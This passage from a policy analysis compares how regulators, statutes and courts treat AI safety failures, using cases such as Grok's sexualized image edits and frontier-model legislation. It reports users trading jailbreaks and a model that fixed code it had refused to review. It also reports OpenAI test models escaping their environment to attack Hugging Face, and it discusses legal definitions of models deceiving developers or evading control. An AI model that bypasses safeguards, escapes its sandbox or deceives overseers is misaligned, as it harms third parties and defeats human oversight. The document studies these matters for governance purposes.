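Ofcom's powers also depend on Grok's connection to X. Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore pursue X over what Grok posted there, but it may have no power over much of what people do with a standalone chatbot.

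According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's latest step was to narrow the case to illegal content in October. It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. After almost eleven months, it had not published provisional findings. The US government acted far faster against Claude Fable 5 but gave Anthropic no such chance to respond.

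The American lawsuits focus on product design. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as saying weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Jones also argues that X misled people in January because the app and website still allowed what X had said it was stopping. X's announcement referred only to Grok's account on X, so the court may have to decide whether an ordinary user would have noticed the difference. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation.

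### Why blaming the users was not enough

Musk wrote on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X promised to suspend offenders and report them to the police. Offenders deserve these penalties, but punishing them does not settle whether the developer should have blocked their requests. xAI could not say that the requests looked harmless, as a developer can when its model writes an ordinary-looking phishing email.

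xAI had plenty of warning that people would misuse Grok's image editing. It had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and in August 2025 it added a mode for adult content to Grok's website. AI Forensics reports that requests to undress people on X grew throughout December. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls. The apology came from the chatbot, not the company, but anyone at xAI could have read it. X introduced its first restriction eleven days later. AI Forensics argues that this was foreseeable misuse because nobody had to circumvent anything.

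Blocking these edits would also have done little harm to legitimate users. If 10% of the 1.8 million images had the subject's consent (an invented figure), a complete block would have stopped 1.62 million abusive images and 180,000 permitted ones. By contrast, the wider safety margin in the earlier cybersecurity example blocked mostly legitimate requests. Most people blocked from making a permitted edit of their own photo could have used ordinary editing software instead.

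xAI could also have spared some of those users by asking for permission. A group of 35 attorneys general asked the company to let all X users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That would not protect someone whose photo a stranger uploads, but it would protect people who post their own.

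Other companies had already shown that safeguards were possible. Jones argues that most major AI developers designed their products not to produce sexualized images, while xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and barely restricted sexual content. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they somewhat overstate the rivals' record. Indicator, citing *Wired*, notes that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make nonconsensual sexualized images. Still, having a safeguard that sometimes fails is different from leaving it out.

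The best evidence that xAI could have done more is that X greatly reduced these images on its platform within days once governments complained. It could probably have done so before launch. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X did use digital fingerprints to detect known abusive images, but this method can't detect newly generated ones.

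### What a free tool inside X added

Software for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok could do it. Indicator writes that dedicated services "make millions and reach millions". Someone determined to make such an image could already do so, which suggests that Grok's marginal uplift was small.

That holds for a determined person, but it leaves out everyone who would not have bothered to find a dedicated tool. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a day already use dedicated tools and 90% of them succeed. A free tool on a social network then attracts 100,000 people a day, including the original 1,000, and 95% of them succeed.

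Extra images if only the original users count: 1,000 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 50 a day

Extra images if everyone counts: (100,000 × 0.95) − (1,000 × 0.90) = 94,100 a day

The tool barely improves anyone's chance of success, but it multiplies the number of images by more than 100. With a bioweapon, most of the danger may depend on whether a few people can succeed at all. Making these images was already easy, so the number of people who tried mattered far more.

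The record on X fits this explanation. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing an edited picture of himself, and 14 times as many in the next nine. The number fell significantly when X began to charge. Before then, verified users had made only 22% of the images, so most came from users without a paid subscription. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as the trend faded, but a small fee or a little inconvenience probably put many people off.

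Grok also published the images. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else, so an altered picture could appear under the original, where the person's friends and colleagues would see it. With a separate tool, an abuser has to save the image and find an audience. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that the 35 attorneys general called Grok unique in its connection to a social network with a huge user base.

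Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made about 42 times as many sexualized images of women in nine days, though the comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture. Nobody has a reliable count of what people make with private tools, so Grok's share of all such material is unknown.

### xAI's defense and free expression

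SpaceXSI says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. This explains some of what happened, since Jones himself says users traded jailbreaks to get around the limits Grok did have, but it does not explain why simple requests worked without a jailbreak. The attorneys general appreciated that xAI had met with them to discuss its efforts, but they were not convinced it had solved the problem.

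AI Forensics wants tougher rules but accepts that no developer can eliminate every harmful output. It proposes asking which safeguards a company chose and how well they worked. This is more reasonable than treating each bad image as proof of a failure, which would hold developers to an impossible standard.

Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. His suspicion of European regulators has support in Washington. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to a €120 million EU fine, though the fine mainly concerned X's blue checkmarks and had nothing to do with Grok's images. But even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who co-sponsored the federal law against such deepfakes, called many of Grok's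 images unacceptable and said "guardrails should be put in place".

The censorship objection is weak for sexualized pictures of private people and fails entirely for pictures of children. It is stronger for public figures, who appeared in 6% of the images that AI Forensics collected. A third of them were politicians, and a crude picture of a politician can be satire. A ban on showing real people in revealing clothing would also stop a swimwear company from editing its own advertisements with the consent of the person pictured. AI Forensics wants the law to cover humiliating alterations beyond "sexually explicit" images, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab. These alterations also cause real harm, but a wider definition would require developers to block more lawful expression.

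## How laws and official guidance define the failure

Regulators pursued X over Grok's images using laws on online platforms, public decency and consumer protection. The newest American laws on frontier models, in California and New York, would have helped little because they target disasters that kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property.

Anyone drafting a law on AI safety failures has to decide whether to count a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or a harm that has already happened. If someone finds a universal jailbreak but nobody has yet used it for an attack, the safeguard has failed, but a law that counts only harm would not treat this as a failure.

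### What California counts as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

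A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
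- evade the control of its developer or user

In California's definition of catastrophic risk, the item on weapons covers people who misuse a model, but the item on cyberattacks mostly does not. If a criminal jailbreaks a model, gets it to write an exploit and personally uses the exploit to do $2 billion of damage, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human directed it. The same damage would probably count if the criminal had given an AI agent a target and left it to work unsupervised. Much of what Anthropic tries to block on Fable 5, such as writing exploits for anyone who asks, is therefore not a catastrophic risk under this definition.

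According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill once had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which amendments merged into the definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Each large developer now sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, without needing state approval.

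SB 53 is more useful for finding out what a developer meant to block. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. After an incident, outsiders can compare these with what the model did to tell whether the developer set a limit in the wrong place or the limit failed. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises enforceable, but a company that promises little can easily comply.

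### Public information as the baseline

SB 53 does not count the risk from information in a model's answer as a catastrophic risk if the public can already get that information in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. This exclusion writes a version of marginal uplift into law.

The baseline includes books, websites and ordinary software but excludes foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A developer therefore cannot exclude a dangerous answer from the definition by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. This prevents the baseline from rising gradually as successive models give more dangerous answers.

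This exclusion would also have changed the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's main defense was that weaker AI models could do everything in Amazon's report, but that is irrelevant to the exclusion. The company would have had to show that the same information was available from a non-AI source, which would have been easy for the flaws that were already public but harder for the ones Amazon's researchers had planted.

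The phrase "substantially similar form" is open to dispute. The steps for making a virus might be scattered across 40 papers, some of them with mistakes. A model that collects the steps, corrects them and answers a beginner's questions provides help that no library does, even if every fact is public. The exclusion should not cover that help, since much of the uplift comes from gathering and explaining the material, but a developer's lawyers could still argue that the model revealed nothing new.

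The baseline may also rise over time. If someone posts a model's dangerous answer on a public website, a developer could say that the website is now the source. Public results from a narrow AI tool like MegaSyn, the drug-discovery software, could also count as part of the baseline, because such a tool is probably not a "foundation model", a term that requires broad training data and general output.

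### When a company has to report

Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
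- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Of the four items, only the one on deception does not require harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the behavior. If outside testers found a universal jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone used it and people were hurt. Amazon's finding would not have qualified either.

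It is odd to treat deception by a model as an early warning but not the collapse of its safeguards against human attackers. One reason for the difference is that testers find jailbreaks all the time, and an office that received a report of every one would struggle to notice the few that mattered. A severity scale could solve this by setting the level above which developers must report a jailbreak, but the existing scales are company and industry proposals, and SB 53 does not refer to them.

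### New York's changing rule on harm by other people

A developer whose model helps a terrorist will naturally blame the terrorist. New York's legislators dealt with this problem in three ways while writing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, treated harm inflicted by another person as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. This is close to a test of marginal uplift, although the clause did not specify a baseline.

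The version that became law in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), replaced this with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. A different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

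The change would matter for an attack that no known safeguard could have stopped. Under the early version, the harm would count if the model had made the attack much easier. Under the 2025 version, it would not count, because the developer could not reasonably have prevented it.

The 2025 text also treated a critical failure of technical controls, or unauthorized use of a model, as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have met that test even if no one had been hurt. The text would also have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

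New York's legislature repealed the 2025 text of the RAISE Act and adopted a replacement, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement will not begin until January 2027.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident essentially as California does, with the same exclusion for public information. It no longer has a test for harm by another person, and only preserves a large developer's right, also in the 2025 text, to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

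This protects developers less than it may seem to. The definition of catastrophic risk still includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, even though someone else has to build and release the weapon. A developer can dispute the blame for an attack, but the attacker's guilt would not excuse the developer's failure to publish a framework or report the incident. Fines apply to such failures, to misleading statements and to breaches of the developer's own framework. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text.

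New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the most powerful general-purpose models because of their "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's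 threshold.

Capability determines which developers have the extra duties. These include testing their models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, securing the models and reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Good safeguards do not remove a model from the category, but they matter when the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The 2025 Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes cyberattack risk as including making sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people. The European definition therefore clearly covers a criminal who personally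 uses an exploit from a jailbroken model, which California's definition does not seem to cover.

A serious incident under the Act is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

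The code sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. A single death can count as a serious incident, and so could a large number of sexualized images if they breached obligations that protect people's rights. The first report is due within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model (including theft of its weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for several other harms. A jailbreak that has not led to any of these outcomes is not a serious incident under the code either, although the developer should consider it when assessing risk.

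The code also lets a developer do a lighter assessment of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code appeared.

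The developer also needs enough information about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which it will rarely have for a rival's closed model. This addresses one of Williams and colleagues' worries about using competitors as a baseline, because a company cannot just assume that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own. The comparison only reduces testing, and does not let a developer ignore a risk because someone else has already created it.

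### The revoked American definition and NIST's draft

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went furthest in judging models by capability alone. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to make a biological weapon.

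Models met Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if their developers had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the draft guidance that NIST published that month still has the same definition in its glossary.

Ignoring safeguards makes sense when the government only wants to know which models to watch. Safeguards can fail, and anyone with a model's weights can remove them. But the definition can't be used to identify a safety failure, because a model with excellent classifiers and one with none would get the same label.

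Elsewhere, the voluntary NIST draft fills in some of what its definition lacks by telling developers to measure marginal risk against the tools attackers already have, including "existing models". California made the opposite choice. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, marginal risk falls under the NIST draft, but California's exclusion still does not apply.

Developers would then test their safeguards and estimate the "residual risk" that remains with the safeguards in place. NIST calls any issue that could lead to misuse, including a weak safeguard, a "model flaw". Amazon's discovery that Fable 5 would fix code it had refused to review could therefore be a model flaw with almost no marginal risk, and that description fits the public evidence.

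Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, welcomed the first draft from NIST but thought its scope was unclear. They estimated in 2024 that developers had released at least 180 models that met the technical parts of the definition, such as the number of parameters, but few if any seemed to present a serious risk. Since "serious risk" had no clear meaning, a cautious company might apply the guidance to a harmless model. Specialized biological models might fall outside the definition even when they were dangerous.

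GovAI's researchers also objected to basing release decisions on whether a model's estimated risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. If a model might cause anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths a year, a limit of 10 doesn't determine whether to release it. They preferred capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. A company would release a model only if it lacked the dangerous capability or had adequate safeguards. Estimates of harm would mainly help set the thresholds.

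NIST's second draft moved in this direction. In the first draft, NIST told developers to identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk. In the corresponding passage of the second, it tells them to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards. Developers must still estimate the residual risk to judge whether it is acceptable. That seems unavoidable, because setting a sensible capability threshold depends on a sound estimate of harm.

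### Would a court call it a defect?

Victims seeking compensation usually have to rely on older rules, which courts developed for products such as cars and power tools. In much of the United States, a product has a defective design if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design, and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

The seller has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes because they know that people crash. The alternative design must also leave the product useful. A kitchen knife can kill, but it is not defective, because a blade too blunt to stab anyone would be bad at cutting food.

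American law has a separate category for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. With a jailbroken model, a court would more likely ask whether the design was reasonable, because although the model did something its developer meant to prevent, every copy has the same weakness.

Here is how the design test might apply to a model with a narrow jailbreak and to one released without safeguards. The dollar figures are invented.

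| | Guarded model with a narrow jailbreak | Model released without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Was the misuse foreseeable? | Jailbreaks in general were, but perhaps not this one | Yes, because anyone could simply ask |
| Safer design | A stricter classifier | The classifiers that competitors already use |
| Harm it would prevent each year | $200,000 | $40 million |
| Its yearly cost, including blocked legitimate work | $3 million | $5 million |
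| Likely result | No defect | Defect |

The developer of the guarded model has a good defense, because the stricter classifier would cost 15 times as much as the harm it prevented. That defense could weaken once someone reports the jailbreak, because the developer then knows about this particular misuse. If a cheap fix exists, leaving the model unchanged becomes harder to justify.

Competitors' classifiers are strong evidence that a safer design was feasible for the unguarded model. A developer that releases the model's weights could argue that users would remove any safeguard. The plaintiff would then have to propose a more drastic change, such as removing dangerous training data or keeping the weights private, and the developer could argue that a model without public weights is a different product.

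Marginal uplift is relevant to causation because a developer might argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with another company's model. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. If they did, each developer could make the same argument, and none might have to pay.

It is also not certain that American courts will treat a chatbot as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. Florida is testing the question in court. On June 1, 2026, it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts that include strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

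Florida's case concerns ordinary conversations rather than weapons. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI CEO*, Florida alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit above safety and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. If a court allows the strict liability claim, plaintiffs will have a precedent for applying the design test to other kinds of harm.

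### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during cybersecurity tests and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He relied on two broader laws that did not require him to show 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

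The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several claims:

- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during testing that it includes in its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers.
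- It told the public that it tested models securely and monitored them closely, but did not follow its own policies.

The claim about omitted safeguards is weaker than it sounds because testers often have to switch off refusals, as Anthropic did in its uplift trial. A test of hacking ability would be useless if the model declined to hack. The safer feasible design was probably a better-isolated test environment and closer monitoring, rather than a more obedient model. Bonta's claims about isolation and missed warnings are much stronger if he can prove them.

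OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This suggests that such measures were feasible, though courts often restrict the use of later improvements as proof of earlier fault. Xinhua also reports that California alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If this is true and many of the incidents came before the July attack, it would be hard to call the attack unforeseeable.

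As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. In its complaint, however, California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents.

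Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a partial defense. If nobody can solve a problem, one company's failure to solve it is not evidence that the company was careless. But a whole industry can be careless, and companies have reason to isolate agents well because it is difficult to make them obey instructions.

The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the business practices law. There are two named defendants, so if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents:

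80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

On this count, the fines would hardly matter to OpenAI, but an order to change its testing could affect every model it develops. A court could count violations differently, though, and reach a much larger sum.

The case does not fit easily into the misuse categories, because no human attacker asked the models to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to test the capability the models used, but the limit on where they could use it failed.

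### Voluntary access backed by export controls

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could test a model's capabilities and safeguards while there was still time to change them. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best model within hours may not feel free to refuse such a request, even if it legally can.

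An ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, so applicants know what to prove and can challenge a refusal. The 2026 ban on dangerous pathogen research is vague in places, but scientists can read its definitions and argue about them. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November officials were still withholding information about the framework for frontier models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government is judging a model's raw capability, the strength of its safeguards or its marginal uplift over other models.

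Officials have a reason to keep the exact tests secret, since publishing them would help a developer train its model to pass and might give attackers ideas. That reason does not justify withholding the general standard. For example, the government could announce that it objects to any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, without revealing the test questions.

### Where each text draws the line

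| Text | What it counts | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly outcomes: mass casualties or $1 billion in damage; also deception by a model | Public sources other than foundation models | Developers set thresholds; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | The same as California | The same as California | Developers set thresholds; a state office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue |
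| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Outcomes, preventable harm by others and critical failures of safeguards | None stated | Developers, subject to a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability for coverage, safeguards for acceptable risk, outcomes for serious incidents | The most advanced models for coverage; a qualifying reference model for lighter assessment | Developers, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
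| 2023 US definition (revoked) | Capability, regardless of safeguards | For weapons, what non-experts could already do | Developers, with reports to the federal government |
| NIST's second draft | Capability, safeguards and expected harm | Tools attackers already have, including AI models | Developers, voluntarily |
| US product-liability design test | Harm that a safer design could have prevented | A reasonable alternative design | Courts |
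| California's complaint against OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards in testing and misleading statements | OpenAI's own promises and what it could foresee | A state court |
| June 2026 executive order | Not public | Not public | Federal officials, with developers' voluntary cooperation |
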